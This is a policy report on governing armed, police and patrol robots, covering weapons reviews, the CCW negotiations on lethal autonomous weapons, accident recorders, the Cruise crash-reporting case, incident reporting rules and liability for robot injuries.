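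Russia's Defence Ministry issued a concept for AI weapons in 2022 that includes human control and responsibility among its principles. There is little public evidence of how Russian units apply the concept, or of what tests a robot must pass before units receive it.

### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. No international body checks the state's conclusion, and the state need not publish it. The UK, Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy has required legal reviews since the 1970s.

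A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, as with blinding lasers. The reviewer then asks whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use, so their approval does not cover every attack later made with it.

Legal review of the remotely fired gun should be fairly simple, because lawyers have been reviewing machine guns for decades. Review of the sentry depends on whether its software can tell a soldier from a farmer, or from a soldier who is surrendering. To judge this, a lawyer needs test results from places like those where the army will use the sentry, not just a description of the gun.

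Only about twenty of the protocol's more than 170 parties are known to have a formal procedure for these reviews. The real number may be higher, since some states keep their reviews secret. A small army that buys its robots abroad may rely on the seller's review, although the seller may have assumed a different terrain or enemy.

Software updates put this system under strain because a review approves a weapon as it was when the reviewer examined it. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that its sentry mistakes a civilian for a soldier less than once in 1,000 encounters. If it makes no mistakes at all in testing, the number of independent test encounters needed is:

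ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

At 200 encounters a day, the testing takes 15 days. If the manufacturer updates the recognition software every two weeks to deal with new camouflage, the results will always be for an old version. Simulation can speed up the testing, but only to the extent that the simulated civilians behave like real ones. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to test, because its behaviour can change without an update.

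A full review after every update would be wasteful, since a corrected map has little bearing on whom the robot shoots. The directive requires a new senior review only when a weapon's algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change "substantially" enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The HALO Act would use "materially" and drop the reference to the scope of that approval, which is probably stricter. Under either wording, managers of a programme that is behind schedule have a reason to call an update minor. A list of changes that always trigger a new review, starting with any retraining of the software that recognises people, would leave less room for argument.

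### Who certifies an unarmed robot?

Armed forces usually set the rules for their own ground robots. A weapons review does not cover a supply robot because it is not a weapon, and military exclusions in EU law and the ISO standards exempt it from most outside checks if it was built specially for an army.

In the United States, the main safeguard is MIL-STD-882E, the system-safety standard. It puts a hazard that could kill someone in the most severe category. If the programme rates the probability as "remote", the risk is "serious", and under the usual acquisition rules a senior executive must accept it. If the programme rates the probability as "improbable", the risk drops to "medium", and the programme manager can accept it. So the manager responsible for delivering the robot on time may also decide that it is safe enough, based on a probability their own team estimated.

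The US Army's test command also issues a safety release before soldiers use new equipment in a trial. This check is stronger because the command is separate from the programme. But the federal workplace safety rules that OSHA oversees do not apply to military personnel or to "uniquely military" equipment. In the UK, the Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence, regulates safety. The civilian Health and Safety Executive can formally censure the ministry after an accident but cannot prosecute it.

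These systems mostly protect soldiers, who have been briefed on the robot. A civilian may meet the same machine on a village road at night without a briefing. An army could ask an outside laboratory to test how well its supply robots detect people, and publish the result for peacetime use. This would reveal very little to an enemy, and the army could still accept a higher risk near the front, where waiting for a perfect obstacle sensor may cause more deaths than it prevents.

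### How much flexibility do armies need?

Military planners have good reasons to resist fixed rules. An enemy can jam the link to an operator, and drone attacks can be too fast or too numerous for a person to approve every shot. A statute that specified one method of control might also be out of date before a robot entered service. The pressure to move quickly is increasing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). By December, an internal Pentagon memo had set near-term deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

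Critics reply that speed is part of the danger. At a hearing in Washington in September, they warned that AI could propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An operator with two seconds to approve each target is formally in control but can do little more than accept what the machine proposes. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the attempts in Congress but find that they leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

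The risk that an operator might react too slowly is a reasonable argument for letting a gun shoot down drones by itself, but a weak one for letting a sentry robot shoot people by itself. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last 300 metres to a base in 10 seconds. A person walking the same distance at 1.5 metres per second takes 200 seconds, which is usually enough time for an operator to look, call out a warning and decide. If the link to the operator is jammed, the robot can raise an alarm and leave the decision to the soldiers inside.

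The need for flexibility does not justify weak testing either. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an adaptive enemy. Liang notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

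## What does international law require of armed robots, and why is there no treaty?

International law already limits what an army may do with an armed robot, even where the army's own policy allows more. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers a robot's gun just as it covers a rifle. But no treaty specifically covers weapons that choose their own targets. The main forum for negotiating one decides by consensus, so the United States and Russia, which do not want binding rules, can each block a treaty there.

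### Guarding a road that civilians also use

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I. The United States is not a party but accepts many of them as customary law, which binds every state.

Under the duty of distinction, soldiers may attack only military objectives, enemy fighters and civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting. They may not attack anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires soldiers to do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, give a warning when circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

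These duties fall on people, because a machine has no legal obligations. A soldier firing a gun remotely can make the judgments they require before each shot, as far as the image on the screen allows. With a robot that fires by itself, the commander has to make most of these judgments before switching it on.

Suppose a captain wants to put such a robot beside a road that the enemy uses to bring up ammunition. Farmers and a bus use the road too. Of 400 vehicles a day, 20 are military. The robot's software recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian ones for military. If it fires at everything it classifies as military, its expected targets each day are:

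- military vehicles: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- civilian vehicles: 380 × 0.01 = 3.8

About one target in six is civilian, which would be very hard to defend when a soldier with a camera could check each vehicle. If the enemy then switches to another route and only two military vehicles a day still use this road, the robot fires at an average of 1.9 military vehicles and about 4 civilian ones each day. Two-thirds of its targets are now civilian, although the software is no worse. The captain therefore needs recent knowledge of who uses the road as well as an error rate from a test range.

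That knowledge goes out of date, so the captain has to limit how long the robot may fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, gives an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus that carries soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A captain may know that only troops will use the road during the next two hours of curfew, but cannot know who will be on the bus days later.

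The type of target also matters. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so recognising one reliably is most of what a robot must do to establish that it is a lawful target. A pickup truck is a military objective only if the enemy is using it for military purposes or is about to, and a robot cannot tell that from the truck's shape. People are harder still to judge, because a soldier who was a lawful target a moment ago may have dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

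Proportionality depends on information the robot may not have. An ammunition lorry could explode beside the bus, and destroying the lorry has more military value during an enemy offensive than on a quiet day. The captain could set the robot not to fire if any other vehicle is within 100 metres. This rule is crude, but engineers can test it. The captain also needs a way to call off the attack. If jamming could cut the link, the robot should stop firing when it loses contact or reaches its time limit.

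Whether a self-firing robot is lawful therefore depends on where it is used, what it fires at and how long it operates. A captain could probably use one lawfully against tanks for an hour on a desert road that civilians have left, but it is hard to see how a captain could lawfully let it fire at people for a week on the road to a village market.

### Meaningful human control

Many diplomats and campaigners call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. This requirement is meant to rule out cases where a person presses a button without understanding what will happen.

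The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under "tracing", the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

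The captain has reasons to stop ammunition lorries and to spare farmers. A robot that keeps firing at a lorry after the driver has climbed out with a white flag responds only to the first reason, so it fails the tracking condition. The tracing condition can fail even if the robot works well, because there may be no one who understands both the software and the road. The engineer who understands the software may be in another country and not know the road, and the captain may have received the robot only yesterday, with a ten-page manual.

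On this account, having a person approve every shot is not enough if that person has no time to understand the target. It is also not always necessary, because a well-designed system might meet both conditions without anyone watching. However, the tracking condition is difficult to test. An inspector can measure whether a robot stops within two metres, but there is no agreed way to measure how well it responds to reasons. An army could at least simulate surrenders, injuries and farmers passing by, and count how often the robot fires.

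The United States prefers the term "human judgment", used in Directive 3000.09, to "human control". A commander can exercise judgment once, when deciding to deploy a weapon, whereas control suggests continuing influence over what the weapon does. If a commander reasonably decides to deploy a robot on Monday and it does something bizarre on Thursday, the commander has exercised judgment, but it is hard to say that anyone had control. In practice, the directive's rules on testing, time and area narrow this difference.

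### What the draft text would prohibit

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties and adds a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In 2023 the parties asked the group to agree on "elements" of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

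The result was a draft that diplomats called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), counts a weapon as a LAWS if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters in advance. A robot ordered to shoot any tank on the road tonight would therefore qualify, but a remotely fired gun would not.

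At the group's September 2025 session, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the group needed consensus, and a few delegations obtained last-minute changes before it adopted its report on 4 September 2026. For the final report, the comparison below relies on the ICRC, France's statement and *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

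| Issue | Draft, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | No specific ban |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Types of target, duration and area | States should limit them | States should limit them |
| Switching the weapon off | Timely shut-off or a self-deactivation mechanism | Shut-off where feasible |
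| Weapon changes its own mission | Not significantly without human intervention | Left for later discussion |
| Responsibility | Stays with people and states | Stays with people and states |

Even the December draft mostly repeated existing law. For instance, it prohibited the use of inherently indiscriminate LAWS, but the law already prohibits all inherently indiscriminate weapons. The draft's practical measures were more useful, because a lawyer could ask the captain beside the road for a time limit, a defined area and a list of target types. But these were measures that states "should" take, so even a binding protocol with the same wording might not have made them compulsory.

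The ICRC wants two additions that would change the law. The first would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which makes sense because a sentry robot that shoots whoever walks past has much in common with a mine. The second would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, so the captain's robot could fire at tanks but not at the bus, whoever was on board.

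Diplomats disagreed about how much the September report had achieved. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called it "a monumental result", according to a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria said the outcome fell well below its expectations, while the United States praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on "control and human judgment". The report now pairs control with human judgment, but Italy noted that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly", so the wording leaves open how directly a person must be involved in the decision to fire.

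### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November, ended without agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the final document, the experts will draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The instrument is to specify how the law of armed conflict applies to LAWS and how states can implement it. The experts will also consider whether the law needs further development.

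The group will now write an instrument, which goes further than the list of elements required by the 2023 mandate. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and must report to the parties' 2028 meeting and recommend whether to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. But any state can still block a recommendation to make it binding.

Løvold's account of the last night, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), favours the treaty's supporters. A majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028. They gave up the commitment to a protocol, and at about two in the morning they were offering to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

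Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements while negotiating instead of repeating the same discussions. Austria also warned that national interpretations of the law could diverge. The seven are right that ten years of talks are enough preparation, but a negotiating mandate would not have removed the veto, which Russia used to block the mandate in 2026 and could have used as easily to block the protocol in 2027.

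The United States wanted a non-binding document, arguing that states could revise it more easily as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about revision is reasonable for technical details such as test methods. It is much weaker for the question of whether a robot may search for and attack people, because the answer should not change with each software update. The American plan would also have taken longer, producing a first version by the end of 2029, two years after the seven states' draft.

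**Russia** holds that existing law is enough and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control, which would let a state approve almost any arrangement it already has. Like the United States, it expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians. They may be right, because a robot does not panic and can hold fire without risking a soldier's life. But a remotely operated robot can hold fire too, so the argument supports keeping soldiers out of danger more than it supports automating the choice of target.

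The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to JURIST, a legal news service. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It fears that anti-personnel robots would endanger civilians and soldiers who surrender, and would spread to armed groups and police forces.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, criticised the mandate as diluted and warned that delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already using the technology. Halfway through the conference, it published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government that is open to talks may still reject the ban that the campaign wants.

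Several important states took positions in between. France had said in September that a mandate to negotiate was possible, but that it would work for one everybody could accept. India asked for more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. China supported developing rules by consensus, then abstained in October on a resolution that urged the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. A United Nations committee passed the resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it.

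### Why a CCW instrument would not settle police use

The CCW applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence, so a protocol to it would not normally cover a police robot in Dallas or Marseille. Those cases fall under human rights law, which is stricter. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer may not kill a suspect who poses none. A robot that lawfully guards a road against enemy troops could therefore be illegal to use at a bank robbery, even if it identified everyone correctly.

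A ban on using a weapon in war does not automatically apply to the police. For example, states may not use tear gas as a method of warfare, but their police may use it to control riots.

A protocol could still help indirectly. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover developing anti-personnel LAWS as well as using them, and if armies could not order such robots, manufacturers would have fewer models to offer police. But the ban would not cover robots that a person steers and fires, which are the ones American police have considered.

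### Should willing states write their own treaty?

Løvold argues that states wanting to protect people from these weapons must now pursue rules outside the CCW. States have done this for other weapons. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of states negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, and another group banned cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

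The main benefit is that no single state could weaken the text. The ICRC's two additions would have a real chance of being adopted, and the treaty could also cover police use. The Mine Ban Treaty already does, because its members promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Such a treaty would also require its members to stop their own companies from making the banned weapons, and it could make those weapons less acceptable in states that didn't join. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but made very little use of anti-personnel mines in the two decades after it was adopted.

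The obvious drawback is that the treaty would not bind the states most likely to build these weapons. 日本時事新聞 points out that if Japan joined without China, Russia and North Korea, its neighbours' weapons would remain unregulated. A state under attack may also leave the treaty. ThePrint notes that several European countries recently withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. Ukraine would probably not join a ban if Russia stayed out, so the treaty might not affect the war in which armies use the most ground robots.

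Autonomy is also harder to ban than mines. An army can count its mines and destroy them in front of inspectors. But the only difference between a robot that selects its own targets and one whose weapon a soldier fires remotely may be the software.

Fewer states would join a separate process than the 163 that voted for the October resolution, because that resolution asked for negotiations inside the CCW. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned in September against taking the talks elsewhere. South Korea and India also warned against splitting the work between forums, and Russia called it counterproductive. If supporters left the CCW talks, the United States and Russia might lose interest in the CCW text too, and soldiers from different countries could fight side by side under different rules.

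Willing states can draft a short treaty of their own while the CCW talks continue, since the CCW experts will meet for only ten days in 2027. The treaty should concentrate on the ban on weapons that target people, because that rule is the clearest and protects the people whom software is most likely to misjudge. The drafters can offer their text to the CCW if the 2028 report recommends a binding protocol, or sign it as a separate treaty if one or two states block agreement again.

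## How does anyone find out what a robot did?

Nobody can tell by looking at a robot whether its software or a remote operator was in control when it hit someone. The robot's records would show this, if it kept any, but normally only the maker and the deployer can read them. US regulators can demand video from a robotaxi company, but it is doubtful whether any of them could demand a patrol robot's video after it injured a shopper.

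### What a robot has to record

Suppose a patrol robot knocks over a pedestrian, and the guard supervising it says the stop button did nothing. The guard may have pressed it too late, the link may have lost the command, or the brakes may have failed. To determine the cause, an investigator needs to know when the guard pressed the button, how good the link was, when the command reached the robot and how the wheels responded. If the robot was driving itself, the investigator also needs its sensor data, how the software classified the pedestrian and what action it selected. The investigator must also know which software version was running, because an update may have replaced it since.

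These times are useful only if the clocks agree. If the control desk's clock runs two seconds ahead of the robot's, a guard who pressed the button one second before the impact will seem to have pressed it one second after.

Recorders usually overwrite their oldest data because detailed records take up so much space. At the 90 terabytes a year claimed for Knightscope's K5, a one-terabyte recorder would fill up in about four days. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle et al., 2020) gives the typical capacity of an aircraft's flight recorder as 17 to 25 hours, and says a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would cover most collisions but would miss earlier causes, such as a guard muting the alerts an hour before.

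### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. They call it an "ethical black box" because they think it would be unethical not to have one. According to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield wants the law to require it.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. Each record has a date and time, and can include camera images, WiFi strength, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. It can also include the movement the software commanded from a motor and the movement the motor actually made, which would help to distinguish a bad decision from a broken part.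 A separate field holds the robot's own time in case its clock differs from the recorder's.

Most of these fields are optional. The draft has no dedicated field for the robot's software version or for a remote operator's steering commands, though a maker could record them in the fields left free for its own use. Each record has a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which is meant to reveal damaged data. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so a company that altered a record could calculate a new one to match. The draft is labelled version 0.1, and these faults can be fixed, but they would need to be fixed before it was suitable for a patrol robot.

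The group tested the idea by staging accidents for volunteer investigators. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a 2022 trial with a care robot in which the investigators correctly worked out the robot's role by combining its data with witness accounts that were "not always reliable". In a 2023 scenario that involved a software virus, investigators found out why a toy robot dog had started to misbehave, according to RoboTIPS, the group's research project.

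The most informative test involved a powered suit that helps a warehouse worker lift boxes. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated accidents in one day. The worker, "Paul", scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later a box fell on Paul. The manager thought Paul had been too upset to control the suit. But every reading in the log had dropped to zero when the box fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power.

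The investigators could not settle whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he had not. But an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from storing the muscle-sensor data, so they had little confidence in this.

The people who proposed the black box also ran these tests. They don't describe a comparison team that investigated the same accidents without the log, so the tests can't show how much the log improved the findings. The suit's recorder took readings only once a second. A patrol robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could stop between two readings, so it would need a much faster recorder.

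Even with a complete log, investigators still have to work out why an accident happened. Winfield and colleagues recommend "why-because analysis", in which investigators ask of each suspected cause whether the accident would still have happened without it. This helps keep them from blaming whoever was nearest. In the earlier example of the guard who had too little time to respond to an alert, the investigator would go on to ask why the alert came so late.

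From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require part of such a recorder. Autonomous machines with "self-evolving" control systems will have to be able to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. They will also have to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years. But these records serve only to show national authorities that the machine complies, so the Regulation gives an injured pedestrian no right to see them. It also exempts purpose-built police and military robots.

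### The Cruise crash

*Cruise Fined $1.5M for Failing to Report Crash Details* (Hope, 2024) describes a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who then came into contact with a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, which is normally safe.

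The video Cruise first showed California regulators ended when the taxi first stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

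Cruise also had to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Its reports after one day and ten days both left out the dragging, which it added the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith. NHTSA discovered the omission when it requested and watched the video.

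California withdrew Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Newsday reported. The state's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500. In September 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting, including on software updates, according to SFist (2024). That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000. Losing the permit did far more harm to Cruise than these penalties, which were small for a subsidiary of General Motors.

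If no agency had been able to demand the footage, Cruise's written reports might have remained the official account. They described a real crash that a human driver had started, so officials had no obvious reason to doubt them. Witnesses or the injured woman might have contradicted the reports, and a lawsuit might eventually have produced the video, but hundreds of cars could have kept driving with the same fault in the meantime.

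In July 2016, a Knightscope K5 patrol robot collided with a toddler in a Californian shopping centre. The boy's parents told reporters that it ran over his foot and kept going. Knightscope, citing the robot's sensor readings, said that it had swerved and stopped and that the boy ran into it. No public investigation appears to have established who was right. Winfield and colleagues knew of the accident only because the national press had covered it.

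### Who has to report an accident?

NHTSA's crash-reporting order is still in force in a reduced form. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the companies it names have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist. Driverless-car companies also have five days to report crashes that lead to a tow-away, and must report many less serious ones monthly. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced that the agency would keep the order in its current form for now and plans to turn it into a regulation.

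The reporting duty applies if the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid it by handing control to a remote driver at the last moment. Walford (2026) wrote in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July that Tesla had reported a crash classified as a remote operator collision.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers only vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it excludes the K5. If a driverless patrol car like the one Raleigh is considering crashed, the police would not have to report it, because the order does not apply to government bodies. The car's maker would have to report the crash if the order named the company and the company heard about the crash.

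The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. In practice, this duty won't take effect until the postponed high-risk rules do. From December 2027, it could cover a police face-matching system that led to a serious breach of someone's rights, but not a police robot that ran over someone's foot. Whether it will cover patrol robots depends on what the European Commission adds to the machinery rules by August 2028.

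AB 481 requires California police forces to describe their use of the robots it covers in annual reports. These reports can show how many times a force used a robot, but not what the robot's sensors detected before it hit someone. The Policing Project wants forces to disclose the purpose and outcome of each deployment, robots to log operators' commands automatically, and outside officials to carry out audits. The logs would also help establish what happened in an accident.

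Armed forces investigate their own accidents. The American services keep much of a safety investigation confidential so that witnesses will speak freely, though they may publish a separate legal investigation. Britain's Defence Accident Investigation Branch is part of the Ministry of Defence.

| Duty to report | Private patrol robot | Police robot | Military robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA order | No, unless built for public roads | Only the maker of a road vehicle | No |
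| US workplace rules (OSHA) | Only if a worker is badly hurt | Depends on the state | Not for soldiers |
| AI Act or new EU machinery rules | Perhaps, from August 2028 | Some biometric uses, from December 2027 | No, if exclusively military |
| California's annual reports | No | Yes, as a summary | No |
| Military accident rules | No | No | Yes, mostly internal |

### Who should investigate, and who may see the logs?

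Winfield and colleagues propose an investigation team with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the site and an engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer know things nobody else does, but their employers are the most likely to be at fault. The manager and engineer should therefore supply and explain the data, and leave the conclusions to the others.

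No agency investigates robot accidents the way air accident agencies investigate crashes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for specialist inspectors, but only for vehicles on roads. A new agency for patrol robots would probably have too little to do. Using a workplace regulator that can hire experts would be simpler. British safety law already protects the public from risks created by other people's work, so inspectors there can investigate a robot that injures a shopper and demand its records. In the United States, OSHA protects workers and would need wider powers to do the same.

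The contract usually determines who controls the logs, and when a guard company leases its robots, the data may be stored on the maker's servers. A 2015 US law gives the data in a car's crash recorder to the owner or lessee, but it does not cover patrol robots. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users of connected products, including renters, obtain the data they generate. Pedestrians are not users, but under the GDPR they can ask for a copy of their personal data, including video that shows them.

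Companies object that logs reveal **trade secrets**. That justifies restricting publication, but not withholding the data from an investigator. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the name of the system's version, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. The last exception is too generous. Cruise should have disclosed the dragging in its written account, but under this rule it could have asked NHTSA to withhold that disclosure from the public.

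Privacy is a better objection, since a recorder that stores video and sound also records bystanders. A robot could overwrite uneventful data quickly and save only the minutes around a collision, but it may not detect the collision. Knightscope said its K5 registered no vibration alert when it collided with the toddler. A phone number on the robot's body would let an injured person ask the company to save the recording before it was overwritten.

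**Military secrecy** matters most near the front, where an enemy who captures a robot could learn its route or blind spots from the log. An army can encrypt the log to reduce that risk and can delay publishing it, but secrecy doesn't justify withholding it from an inspector with a security clearance. A harder problem is that the log may be lost with the robot, and jamming may prevent the robot from sending it out by radio.

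European rules largely reserve the material from major air accident investigations for improving safety, which encourages witnesses to be honest. When a robot injures someone, that is a good reason to protect a guard's interview, but not to withhold the robot's log from the injured person. Companies may record less if they know a log can be used against them, so the law would have to specify what a robot must record.

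### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

Most existing data covers factory robots, and even that is patchy. Winfield and colleagues searched OSHA's accident records since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. Another US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 alone. A Finnish study of 25 severe accidents found that only about a fifth happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many happened while people were fixing a problem. A guard who tries to free a stuck patrol robot may face a similar risk.

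Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports. They include the collision with the toddler and a K5 that rolled into a fountain in Washington in 2017. A strange accident is more likely to make the news than a minor injury, so these collections show what can go wrong but not how often. There appears to be no public database of accidents involving military ground robots.

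Calculating a rate also requires knowing how much the robots were used. For surgical robots, Winfield and colleagues cite 1,391 reported injuries in more than 1.75 million American operations, or about 8 per 10,000. This rate is rough, because some injuries go unreported and the robots may not have caused all the reported ones. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so its crash counts cannot show which company is safer. Neither injury counts nor hours of use are available for patrol robots.

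A company's clean record proves little without a great many hours behind it. If a company's robots injure nobody in 100,000 hours of patrol, the highest injury rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

−ln(0.05) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 3 injuries per 100,000 hours

At that rate, the fleet of 1,000 robots in the earlier example, which patrols for 8 million hours a year, would injure 240 people a year. The number of people a robot passes would be a better measure of exposure than hours, because a robot meets far fewer people per hour in a locked warehouse than on a crowded street. Deployers could easily collect both figures, because a patrol robot can log its own hours and its cameras already detect people.

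## Who pays when a robot injures someone?

When a private robot injures someone, the company using it usually has to pay if it or its staff were careless, and the maker usually has to pay if the robot was defective. The injured person often struggles to prove carelessness or a defect, because the companies hold most of the evidence. New EU rules make it easier to claim against makers, but the European Commission has dropped a plan to help people claim against companies that use AI.

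### One operator and twenty robots

Suppose a guard company patrols a business park with twenty robots and one remote operator. One night, while the operator is attending to one robot, another knocks down a woman walking home from work and breaks her hip. She does not know why it failed to stop.

She could claim that the operator was negligent, but she would have to show that the operator took less care than a reasonable person in the same job and that this caused her injury. Nobody can watch nineteen robots while helping a twentieth, so the operator may have done nothing wrong. The operator also probably couldn't afford to pay damages.

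If the operator was careless at work, the employer normally has to pay, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is called vicarious liability. In Germany, an employer can avoid it by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. A company is also much less likely to be liable for an independent contractor, so if the guard company outsources its control room, the woman might have to claim against a smaller firm instead. Vicarious liability also depends on a person having been careless. A robot is not legally an employee, so its mistakes alone do not make the guard company vicariously liable.

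The woman's best claim against the guard company is probably that the company itself was negligent in giving one person twenty robots. If the robots need help as often as those in the earlier example, they need 400 seconds of it in every 320-second cycle, which one person cannot provide.

In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a second night operator costs $60,000 a year and would cut the annual chance of a $1 million injury from 10% to 3%. The expected saving is:

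(0.10 − 0.03) × $1,000,000 = $70,000

On these invented figures, the company should have hired the second operator. Courts rarely do this calculation, but they weigh the same factors. The woman must also show that a second operator would probably have prevented this collision. This would be hard to show if she stepped out two metres in front of the robot, because no remote operator could have stopped it in time.

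Finally, she could claim against the robot's maker or a supplier of its parts or software. The rules for these claims differ considerably between the United States and the EU.

### When is a robot defective in American law?

Product liability is mostly state law. In most states, a maker is liable without proof of carelessness if a particular robot left the factory with a fault, such as a badly soldered sensor. If the alleged fault is in the design of the whole model, courts use one of two tests, or both, to decide whether the design is defective.

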